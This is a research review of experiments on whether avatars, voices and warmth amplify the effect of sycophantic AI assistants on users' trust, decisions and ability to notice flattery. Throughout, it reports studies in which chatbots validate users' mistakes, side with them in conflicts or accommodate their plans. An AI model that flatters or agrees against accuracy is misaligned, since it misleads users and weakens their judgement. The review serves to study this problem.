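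*A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), which is less favourable to robots, compared how long people took to do a task and how many errors they made with a humanoid robot and with a virtual agent. The estimates for both outcomes were compatible with a difference too small to matter. If embodiment did affect speed, people were more likely to have been faster with the virtual agent.

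People seemed to find the robot more sociable and acceptable, particularly when it combined implicit signals with explicit messages. However, one experiment included an extra phase that could have changed people's opinions, which makes the comparison less reliable. People again rated the more embodied agent higher, but performance was no better with it. Neither result measures reliance on advice.

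### Eerie faces

According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, an almost human face will put people off. Much of the evidence comes from people looking at pictures or videos, where the character cannot respond to them. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025) reviewed only experiments in which people talked or played with the character. Of more than 21,000 records, 29 studies qualified. Most were of weak to moderate quality, and for most of the studies listed, the reviewers judged it unclear whether the effect had occurred.

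A few studies did find an uncanny valley, including one in which 25 children played a game for 20 minutes and another in which 185 young adults interacted with a face for 45 seconds. The effect is hard to detect partly because researchers need at least three levels of human-likeness to show that approval falls and then recovers. A comparison of one realistic face with one cartoon can only show which of them people prefer.

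Researchers also disagree about where the uncanny valley begins. The review cites a threshold of about 65% human-likeness, but also work that places the strongest effects between 10% and 30% or between 70% and 90%. These percentages depend on how people perceive the character, so a designer cannot avoid the problem just by setting an avatar at 60%.

The review finds stronger support for the perceptual mismatch hypothesis, that characters seem eerie when some of their features are more humanlike than others, such as a lifelike face with a mechanical voice. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of the uncanny valley and trust, includes an experiment in which combining a face with an artificial voice reduced an agent's credibility. If mismatch is the cause, the problem should shrink as synthetic voices improve, but it could return when a developer gives a stiff face an excellent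 voice.

Another possibility is the uncanny valley of mind, in which people may feel uneasy when a machine seems to have thoughts and feelings, even if its face is flawless. This matters more for sycophancy than visual flaws do, because a flattering avatar often claims to admire the user or feel for them. An avatar could therefore backfire if users accept an expression of concern as text but find it disturbing from a face. The reviewed experiments do not establish that this happens.

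### Adding a voice to a language model

Voices are easier to study than faces because a researcher can add speech to a reply without changing its wording. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding speech with 2,165 people in the United States. Participants used what appeared to be a language model. It answered either in text alone or in text with speech, and referred to itself as either "I" or "the system".

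Participants rated the system as more human and its information as more accurate when speech was added. Having the system say "I" also raised accuracy ratings and lowered perceived risk, but only in one of the contexts tested. This is some of the best evidence that presentation alone can make people believe a language model more. However, the experiment measured ratings, not whether people relied on the answers, and the sample was so large that even a small effect could be statistically significant. Participants who heard the answer could also read it, so the experiment did not test speech without text.

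Spoken conversation can also change minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 debate claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after four turns of conversation. In the audio version, 24 people could speak to the model and heard its replies while seeing a transcript. Their opinions moved further in the model's direction than those of a control group that discussed an unrelated topic (p = 0.002).

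The same was true of 32 people who used text, so the experiment shows that a spoken argument can persuade but doesn't show that it persuades better than a written one. The reported numbers also imply that the control group held only nine conversations. The model did almost the opposite of what a sycophant would do, since it supported a claim that participants rated at 50 or below and opposed one that they rated higher. A voice could therefore help an assistant argue against people without making its agreement more convincing.

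Over longer periods, a voice may affect people's relationship with an assistant as well as their trust in it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks with text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Voice users at first appeared less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but these advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice.

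People who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more emotionally dependent on it, but this association does not show whether trust leads to dependence or the reverse. The trial's main outcomes were loneliness and dependence rather than belief in the chatbot's answers. Its results are some evidence against the assumption that a more humanlike channel always creates a stronger attachment.

Realistic sound can worsen people's impression of an assistant. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* describes an experiment in which 24 people had three-minute conversations with an invisible companion. In some conversations, its voice came from a fixed place in the room, and in some it made everyday noises, such as typing on a laptop. Both made the companion feel more present, but the noises also made it seem less attentive, made its messages harder to understand and gave a worse social impression.

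The likely reason is that a person who types while you talk seems not to be listening. Social presence made it possible for the companion to seem rude in the same way. Social presence therefore can't be used as a proxy for trust in these experiments, since someone can seem present and still make a bad impression.

### Adding a face to a language model

The closest test of a visible face on a language model used only ten people. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, practitioners with psychological training each played a distressed first-year student and talked to four assistants for five to seven minutes. Two assistants had only a voice, and two were virtual humans. One assistant in each pair followed a structured method from cognitive behavioural therapy. The practitioners rated each assistant from 0 to 10.

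| Average rating | Voice only | Virtual human |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7.5 | 7.05 |
| Quality of the conversation | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| How well it addressed their concerns | 8.15 | 7.2 |

The virtual humans scored lower than the voice-only assistants on all three ratings. The trust gap of 0.45 points could easily be chance, since it is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5, assuming the 20 ratings of each kind are independent. The comparison also mixed two products. The voice-only assistants used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, while the virtual humans came from a company called Soul Machines. A less pleasant voice or slower replies, rather than the face, could therefore explain the lower ratings.

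The interviews help explain why a face might not increase trust in an emotional conversation. Some participants liked the face's friendly expression, others found the face distracting, and one felt distressed when it looked negative. A participant who preferred the voice said it let them imagine someone they trusted. Younger participants tended to be more positive about the virtual human than older ones, but with only ten participants this is weak evidence.

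Other recent studies measure closeness or mood rather than trust. *CyberSelf* (2026) compared three forms of emotional support in virtual reality: text alone, text with a voice, and text with a voice and an avatar that resembled the user. The version with the avatar gave people the strongest sense of company and improved their mood the most. But avatars don't usually resemble the user, and people may respond to their own face differently than to a stranger's.

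Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes an experiment that comes closer to testing amplification. Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria assigned 350 students to a chatbot with high or low emotional intelligence, presented either as text or in augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real world. Augmented reality strengthened the effect of empathetic replies on how close students felt to the chatbot. It also increased both the gain in their wellbeing and the decline in their wish to spend time with other people.

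If the same pattern held for sycophancy and trust, a virtual body would amplify flattery's effect on trust. But empathetic language can be honest, and people can feel close to a chatbot without believing what it says. The students also watched a video demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them, rather than talking to a virtual companion. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated machines 0.71 standard deviations below humans on qualities such as rapport and empathy in imagined encounters, but found no significant difference in real-time encounters. Imagination may exaggerate the effect of augmented reality in a similar way.

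### Warmth and competence

An avatar could increase trust by making an assistant seem friendlier or more capable. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues compared these qualities in a text chatbot. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and 58 people tried every combination. Participants rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how human it seemed on 7-point scales.

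Moving from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while the same step in warmth raised it by 0.6. Competence had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed, but warmth raised this by 1.3 points, so a chatbot can seem much more human without being trusted much more.

Trust rose between minimal and medium warmth, but did not rise significantly beyond that. Commercial assistants are already polite and encouraging, so adding a smile may not raise trust further. A face that makes an assistant look like an expert could have more effect. The comparison between warmth and competence is not exact, because the size of each effect depends on how strongly the instructions changed the chatbot, and a deliberately incompetent chatbot is easy to distrust.

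Another 57 people interacted with a chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood how the user felt, but did not change when it appeared to share the feeling. Facial expressions are well suited to showing shared feeling, such as sadness at bad news. If this result for words also applies to faces, a sympathetic expression may create a bond without making the assistant's claims more believable.

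The experiment is also relevant to Sundar's prediction that human cues help more with emotional topics than with factual ones. Participants discussed biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. Kadambi and colleagues report that personal topics strengthened the impression of human-likeness and connection. But topic explained little additional variation, and no difference between two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The prediction therefore remains unresolved, especially for a face.

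### The likely effect in current systems

A visible character probably raises trust ratings on questionnaires by a few tenths of a standard deviation on average. Its effects on feelings of company or closeness are often clearer. The effect on people's decisions is probably smaller, and may be close to zero when the advice is good and people can judge its quality. The main exception is trust after errors, where a humanlike agent seems to keep people's confidence for longer if it does nothing else to repair the damage.

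These estimates come largely from older technology, and it is unclear whether they are too high or too low for current assistants. Today's avatars have better voices, more natural movement and replies that fit the conversation, which should make them more convincing than earlier characters with scripted lines. But text assistants have improved too. In an early experiment, a face might have been the only humanlike thing about a computer, whereas a current text assistant can joke, apologise and remember what the user said an hour ago. The effect of a face depends on the difference between an avatar and text alone, and that difference may have shrunk even though the faces are better.

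For current models, the evidence is stronger for voices than for faces. Cohn and colleagues tested more than two thousand people and found that speech made information seem more accurate. The face in the peer-support experiment was, if anything, a disadvantage, but an experiment with ten people is too small to rule out a substantial benefit for the wider public. Findings about speech also don't establish the effect of a face, because a user may accept a natural voice but dislike the character that speaks with it.

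None of these experiments measures how often people follow wrong advice from a current language model with a photorealistic face. A convincing test would have to be large. If 40% of people followed a wrong answer in text and 45% followed it from an avatar, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among a million people who received the same wrong answer, that difference would mean 50,000 more people following it.

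## Experiments on how sycophantic text affects trust and decisions

An avatar can amplify the effect of sycophancy only if sycophancy has an effect. In experiments with text assistants, that effect depends on the topic. People tend to trust an assistant more when it takes their side in a quarrel, but they may trust it less if it agrees with whatever they say when they want the answer to a factual question.

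### Flattery from an early computer

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. According to *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a Japanese paper on how a computer's messages affect mood and choices, each participant thought of an animal, answered the computer's yes-or-no questions about it and judged whether the computer had guessed correctly. The computer gave participants sincere praise, generic feedback, or flattery that they knew had nothing to do with their performance.

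Compared with people who got generic feedback, the flattered participants were in a better mood, thought they had performed better and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much like those who received sincere praise. But with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for sincere praise.

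The computer praised people but did not adapt its stance to match theirs, and the experiment measured liking rather than belief. Flattery between people can make the recipient more willing to accept a request, but according to the Japanese paper, this effect disappears when the flatterer obviously wants to be liked. A computer's transparent flattery could therefore cheer people up without persuading them.

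### Advice about personal conflicts

Current assistants often take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that on general requests for advice, they endorsed the user's actions almost 50% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be wrong. When given statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time.

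Except for the Reddit figure, these rates exclude replies that took no explicit side. On general advice, the median model took an explicit side on only 885 of 3,027 questions.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, such as a conflict over household responsibilities. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or told them they were in the wrong. One experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether it seemed to come from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a modified version of GPT-4o.

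The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic assistant than with the critical one. Performance trust here means competence-based trust.

| Rating | First vignette experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Wish to use the assistant again | +13% | +13% |

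The second vignette experiment gave similar results, including a 43% increase in participants' sense of being in the right and a 21% decrease in their willingness to repair the conflict.

Sycophantic replies changed people's judgement of the conflict less than half as much in the live chat as in the first vignette experiment, but they increased trust in the assistant at least as much. People know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, which probably makes their opinions harder to change.

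The confidence intervals for the live chat imply that sycophancy raised both kinds of trust by about 0.3 standard deviations, close to the average effect of adding a face in the meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues. Sycophancy's effect on participants' feeling that they were in the right was about twice as large.

Cheng and colleagues also examined messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who received a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

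None of the three experiments had a neutral condition. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the trust gap could therefore come from people trusting a model less when it condemns them, rather than trusting it more when it agrees. For example, if average trust were 5.4 after approval, 5.0 after condemnation and 5.4 after a neutral reply, agreement would have added nothing. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took such replies as implicit approval.

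### Factual questions

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found the opposite effect on trust. In the experiment, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. For each question, they gave their own answer, could then check it with a language model, and gave a final answer. They had to use the model for the first question but could ignore it for the other two. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with them.

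Of the 50 people given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the sycophantic version. Reported trust rose among users of standard ChatGPT and fell among users of the sycophantic version.

Participants may have lost trust in Carro's experiment but gained it in Cheng and colleagues' experiments because only Carro's participants could check the answers, since a quarrel has no answer to look up. Carro tested this by revealing the correct answers to half of each group. Among users of the sycophantic model, reported trust fell significantly if they saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not if they didn't (p = 0.26). This suggests that seeing the answers mattered, but the groups were small, and a significant change in only one of them does not show that the two changes differed.

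The behavioural results suggest that checking is only part of the explanation. Of the roughly 25 people who used the sycophantic model without seeing the answers, 16 (about 64%) kept using and following it, compared with 13 (about 52%) of those who saw the answers. Groups this small could easily differ by that much through chance, and both rates are far below the 94% for standard ChatGPT. Of the 16 who continued without seeing the answers, 15 said the model was unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 of them blamed its tendency to agree with them.

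As in the ranking tasks, behaviour is hard to interpret when the model agrees with the participant. Someone who guesses May and sees the model confirm it can "follow" the model by keeping the original guess. Some participants may have kept consulting the model because they were in a paid experiment, while giving its answers no weight.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary assistants. The model's agreement was so exaggerated that many users recognised it as abnormal. Carro also rejected 70 participants, 41% of the total, some because they had not followed instructions and others because the model had given them accurate answers instead of sycophantic ones. The results therefore describe people who received consistent, blatant agreement.

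The studies also differed in their comparison assistants. Carro's control group had a model that could supply a correct answer, whereas the comparison model in Cheng and colleagues' live chat condemned the user. People may find an assistant's agreement attractive when the alternative is condemnation, but useless when they could get a correct answer instead.

### Agreement compared with neutral and ordinary replies

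*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared sycophancy with an assistant's normal behaviour, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, an ordinary version had no special instructions, and two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In a benchmark where a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the strongly sycophantic version almost always gave in.

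The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

| Version | Accuracy after pressure in the benchmark | Discussions in which the user's opinion changed | Discussions in which the user's confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
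| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

On a five-point scale, participants trusted the objective version about half a point less than the ordinary one and found it less respectful and less satisfying. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the ordinary one on these ratings. Users thus seem to rate an assistant lower when it agrees less than usual, but not higher when it agrees more. The ordinary version's average trust rating was already 4.26 out of 5, which left little room for an increase.

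The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. People's confidence fell more often after a discussion with the objective version than after one with the ordinary version, but the overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

In a separate study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on two emails. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, while the others added 7 to 9, but the final emails were no better or worse. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked that the objective version disagreed or how it disagreed, because the instructions changed both.

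In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Oxford and Stanford included a neutral assistant, which the live-chat experiment lacked. The three-week study had 1,364 participants. A control group had no AI assistant, and the others had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. They discussed personal problems where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. To make the neutral version, the researchers used a second model call to remove validating language from each reply.

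Compared with users of the neutral assistant, users of the sycophantic one felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations.

However, they were not significantly more certain of their own views than users of the neutral assistant, only more certain than users of the challenging one. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. These results suggest that much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found in how strongly people felt they were in the right came from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The measures differed, so agreement may still have contributed.

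The three-week experiment also found that users of the neutral assistant preferred friends and family to the AI for advice by a wider margin than users of the sycophantic assistant did, a difference of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Users of the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70) but spent just as much time with other people.

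Their tendency to rate themselves above average also did not increase significantly. By contrast, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which sycophantic chatbots inflated people's opinions of themselves.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three kinds of assistant, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to value its objectivity. People may therefore prefer a sycophantic assistant without thinking its advice is more accurate.

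### Decisions after advice

A person can enjoy an assistant's agreement without acting differently because of it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether sycophancy changes decisions, using about 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to estimating a tax bill. Each person made ten decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without AI, after chatting with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with a more sycophantic one. Most of the decisions affected their pay.

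In one task, for example, people chose how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Suppose that without AI, those leaning towards generosity give $1.80 on average and the others give $0.80, a gap of $1.00. If an assistant makes everyone more committed to their first inclination, the gap grows. If it makes them reconsider, the gap shrinks. The change in the gap is

(change among people leaning up) − (change among people leaning down)

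where "up" means towards a larger number, such as a bigger gift. Across all the tasks, the gap without AI was about 1.03 standard deviations.

| Assistant | Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | Change among people leaning up | Change among people leaning down | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | 77% | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

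The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, but it still reduced the gap by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected sycophantic advice to widen the gap. The more sycophantic assistant left the gap almost unchanged, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the moderating effect of the chat. Compared with the ordinary assistant, the more sycophantic one moved people about 0.1 standard deviations towards their first inclination.

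Conlon and Schwardmann's main explanation is that even slanted advice contains information. Nearly 40% of the ordinary assistant's arguments opposed the user's leaning, and people who talked to it made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Batista and Griffiths had studied a more extreme case, in which an assistant selected only examples that fit the user's guess.

Users may also expect some sycophancy and discount it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users, which fits this explanation but could have other causes. Users might discount sycophancy less if it came from an avatar that seemed sincere.

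The share of supporting arguments in the conversations best predicted the change in decisions, and flattery predicted it least. This suggests a smaller role for an avatar, which can make praise more vivid but does not change which arguments the user hears.

People rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that extra sycophancy did not increase trust. However, the decisions were brief and few involved a user's relationships or identity, so agreement may influence people more after a quarrel.

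*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a single moral decision. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and others didn't discuss it with anyone. The full experiment involved 572 people, including the human advisers.

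Participants rated ChatGPT 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers and 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic. The sycophancy rating was consistent with an analysis of the conversations, in which ChatGPT affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Human advisers are a fairer comparison than Reddit users, who tend to be argumentative.

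Average donations were £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Compared with no advice, ChatGPT's advice could have changed donations by anything from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1, so the experiment rules out a large increase in generosity but not a meaningful decrease.

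Maier and colleagues did not vary sycophancy, so it may not explain the trust ratings either. ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers and more often gave facts and reasons. Someone who receives 500 words of explanation may trust the adviser for its effort or knowledge, whether or not it agrees with them.

The unchanged donations may reflect sycophancy. When the researchers asked the model how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. But when it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the user's perspective. An assistant that held to its original position might have raised donations, or people might have ignored it.

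### The effect that an avatar could amplify

Sycophancy raises trust most clearly when people discuss personal conflicts and the alternative is an assistant that criticises them. It makes people feel better understood and more inclined to follow advice than a neutral assistant does, but it does not clearly make them more certain that they are right. Extra sycophancy seems to add little or no trust compared with an ordinary assistant, which already agrees a good deal. When people want a correct answer, blatant agreement can reduce trust, even if they never find it out.

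Sycophantic text affects decisions less than worries about echo chambers would suggest. The best estimate, from Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks, is a shift of about 0.1 standard deviations towards what people already wanted to do, even though the chatbot was more sycophantic than any of the 102 other models they tested.

Effects of this size make it hard to detect whether an avatar amplifies the effect of sycophancy on trust. If sycophancy raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations in text and an avatar increases that effect by half, the interaction is only 0.15 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 5,600 people, or about 1,400 in each of the four conditions, for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than twice as many as took part in Cheng and colleagues' three experiments combined.

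## Experiments on whether users notice sycophancy

Users who recognise sycophancy can discount it, as many of Carro's participants did when a chatbot agreed with everything they said. Subtler sycophancy is harder to recognise. An avatar might hide it further by distracting users from the words, or expose it by making the assistant seem too eager to please.

### Ways of measuring noticing

Researchers measure noticing in several ways, and the method affects how much of it they find:

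- Open comments reveal what people mention without a prompt. Someone may notice flattery but not think it worth mentioning.
- Direct ratings ask how sycophantic an assistant seemed. Maier and colleagues' participants rated ChatGPT as more sycophantic than human advisers this way, but the question itself can make people suspicious.
- A choice between two assistants can test whether people know which one is sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people which assistant they wanted to keep using, which measures preference instead.
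- Checking behaviour, such as opening a website to confirm an answer, does not depend on what people say. However, people also check honest answers when a question matters to them.

A high rate of noticing can come from sensitivity, the ability to tell sycophantic answers from honest ones, or from bias, a general readiness to suspect any answer. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. It needs the share of sycophantic answers that people flag as sycophantic (H) and the share of honest answers that they flag by mistake (F):

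sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means people cannot tell the answers apart, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to flag anything. The numbers below are invented.

| Assistant | Sycophantic answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | d′ | c |
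|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Avatar that makes people less suspicious | 40% | 9% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Avatar that makes people more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Avatar that makes answers harder to tell apart | 40% | 37% | 0.08 | 0.29 |

An experiment that used only sycophantic answers would find the same fall, from 60% to 40%, whether the avatar had made people less suspicious or less able to tell sycophantic answers from others. A reminder to be careful might help people who are too trusting, but it would do little for people who cannot tell the answers apart.

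### Agreement with novices' mistakes

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on whether users notice sycophancy. The researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to fix two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

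Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, looked for misconceptions in each question and passed them to the chatbot. For example, a student might ask how to fix "underfitting" (when a program's model is too simple for its data) when the model was actually too complex. The less sycophantic chatbot tended to correct such mistakes without special instructions, while the other was instructed to validate them. When a question contained no misconception, the chatbots gave similarly accurate answers.

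Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement in a program's predictions with the less sycophantic chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not significantly better than leaving the program unchanged. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots was significant (p = 0.003).

Students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot significantly improved students' initially wrong beliefs, but the sycophantic one did not. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two, so the main effect was on how strongly students held their beliefs. This effect was smaller among students who often used chatbots.

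Students asked misguided questions and relied on the chatbot about equally often in both conditions. But over-reliance, which here meant acting on unhelpful advice that confirmed a mistake, took up 47% of the work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. One student received irrelevant code that fitted a mistaken idea and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. This student knew about the habit but had no other strategy, so noticing it may not be enough to protect a novice.

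In interviews, Bo and colleagues asked 24 students to describe any differences between the chatbots. Twelve saw none, five mentioned things such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation, and seven described something related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. The researchers therefore report that 71% (17 of 24) did not notice the sycophancy. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%.

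Answers to the open question probably understate what students perceived. Students did not know that the chatbots differed, and they used them for different tasks. Some noticed that one chatbot offered fewer alternatives but blamed their own questions. Students rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness and reliability but rated the less sycophantic one higher for suggesting alternative ideas, so they had perceived part of the difference without attributing it to the chatbot's agreeableness.

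The interviews also cannot separate students' ability to notice a real difference in agreeableness from a tendency to report one regardless. To do that, the researchers would have needed to give some students two identical chatbots and count how many still described one as more agreeable.

Half the students recalled real chatbots giving inconsistent answers to agree with them. But neither frequent chatbot use nor familiarity with the subject predicted who noticed sycophancy in the experiment. This may be because Bo and colleagues varied agreement, not flattery. Three students said they associated an upbeat, agreeable tone with unreliable answers, and one of them would have preferred a rude chatbot. Two others found a friendly tone encouraging. An avatar that smiled while it agreed might therefore make some users wary and reassure others.

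### Agreement that seems objective

People discussing a personal conflict with an AI may mistake its agreement for fair judgement. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to write down their impressions of the AI after such a discussion. Participants used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for the sycophantic assistant as for the critical one, so by this measure they hardly noticed the sycophancy.

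This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the critical assistant was one-sided too. Both assistants also had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, so participants may have judged fairness by the tone. A comparison with an assistant that weighed both sides would show more clearly whether people can recognise honest advice.

Sycophancy may also do more harm when people believe the adviser is objective. In Cheng and colleagues' second vignette experiment, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. These people felt more strongly that they were in the right and were less willing to repair the conflict. The researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than varying it, so some people may have called the adviser objective because its reply had convinced them.

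If the belief does matter, an avatar could offer some protection, because a human face might weaken Sundar's machine heuristic.

### Warmth and the decision to check

Factual answers offer a different test, because a user who doubts them can look them up. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) examined whether a warm manner makes people less likely to do so. The researchers asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, and a chatbot suggested the right answer to three and a wrong answer to the other three. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants.

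Some participants used a neutral chatbot, while others used a warm one that gave the same answers but added emojis, emotional words and the phrase "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which sites they opened.

Warmth had no significant effect on whether people questioned the chatbot further, consulted another AI or opened an ordinary website, but these estimates are imprecise. For ordinary websites, the results are compatible with anything from a 90% reduction in the odds of checking to a tripling.

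Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. Those who generally trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources. Checking did not guarantee that people found the error, since those who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people took the chatbot's answer as a starting point and stopped checking once another source agreed with it.

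The chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (odds ratio 2.1, p = 0.030), and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth amplifies overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was almost as large (odds ratio 1.9) and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer (a change in bias) without making them much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (a change in sensitivity).

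Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four treated it as a negative and three as a positive. The other participants may have been unaware of its influence or thought other reasons were more important.

The experiment tested whether people noticed errors rather than sycophancy. The chatbot answered before participants gave their views, so it was not adapting to them. A sycophantic error is probably harder to catch, because it matches what the user already believes. Participants also rated the warm chatbot only modestly warmer than the neutral one (5.7 versus 4.8 out of 7).

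### Scrutiny in real conversations

Participants in an experiment may be unusually alert because they know researchers are watching. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) instead examined ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. They analyzed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation.

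A language model sorted users' replies into three groups: those that checked the answer ("What is your source?"), those that challenged it (for example by offering a correction) and those that carried on without visible doubt. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of exchanges. In the other exchanges, some may have looked the answer up elsewhere, so the figure measures only visible scrutiny.

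The wording of an answer barely predicted how the user would respond. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to check it relative to accepting it. Features such as links, hedges and appeals to experts together predicted the user's response only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.55 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The opening topic, the purpose of the request and the stage of the conversation were slightly better predictors, scoring 0.59.

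Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned roughly 71% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common when users sought technical help or information than when they worked on writing. As in the experiment on warmth, the user and the situation seem to matter more than the style of a particular answer.

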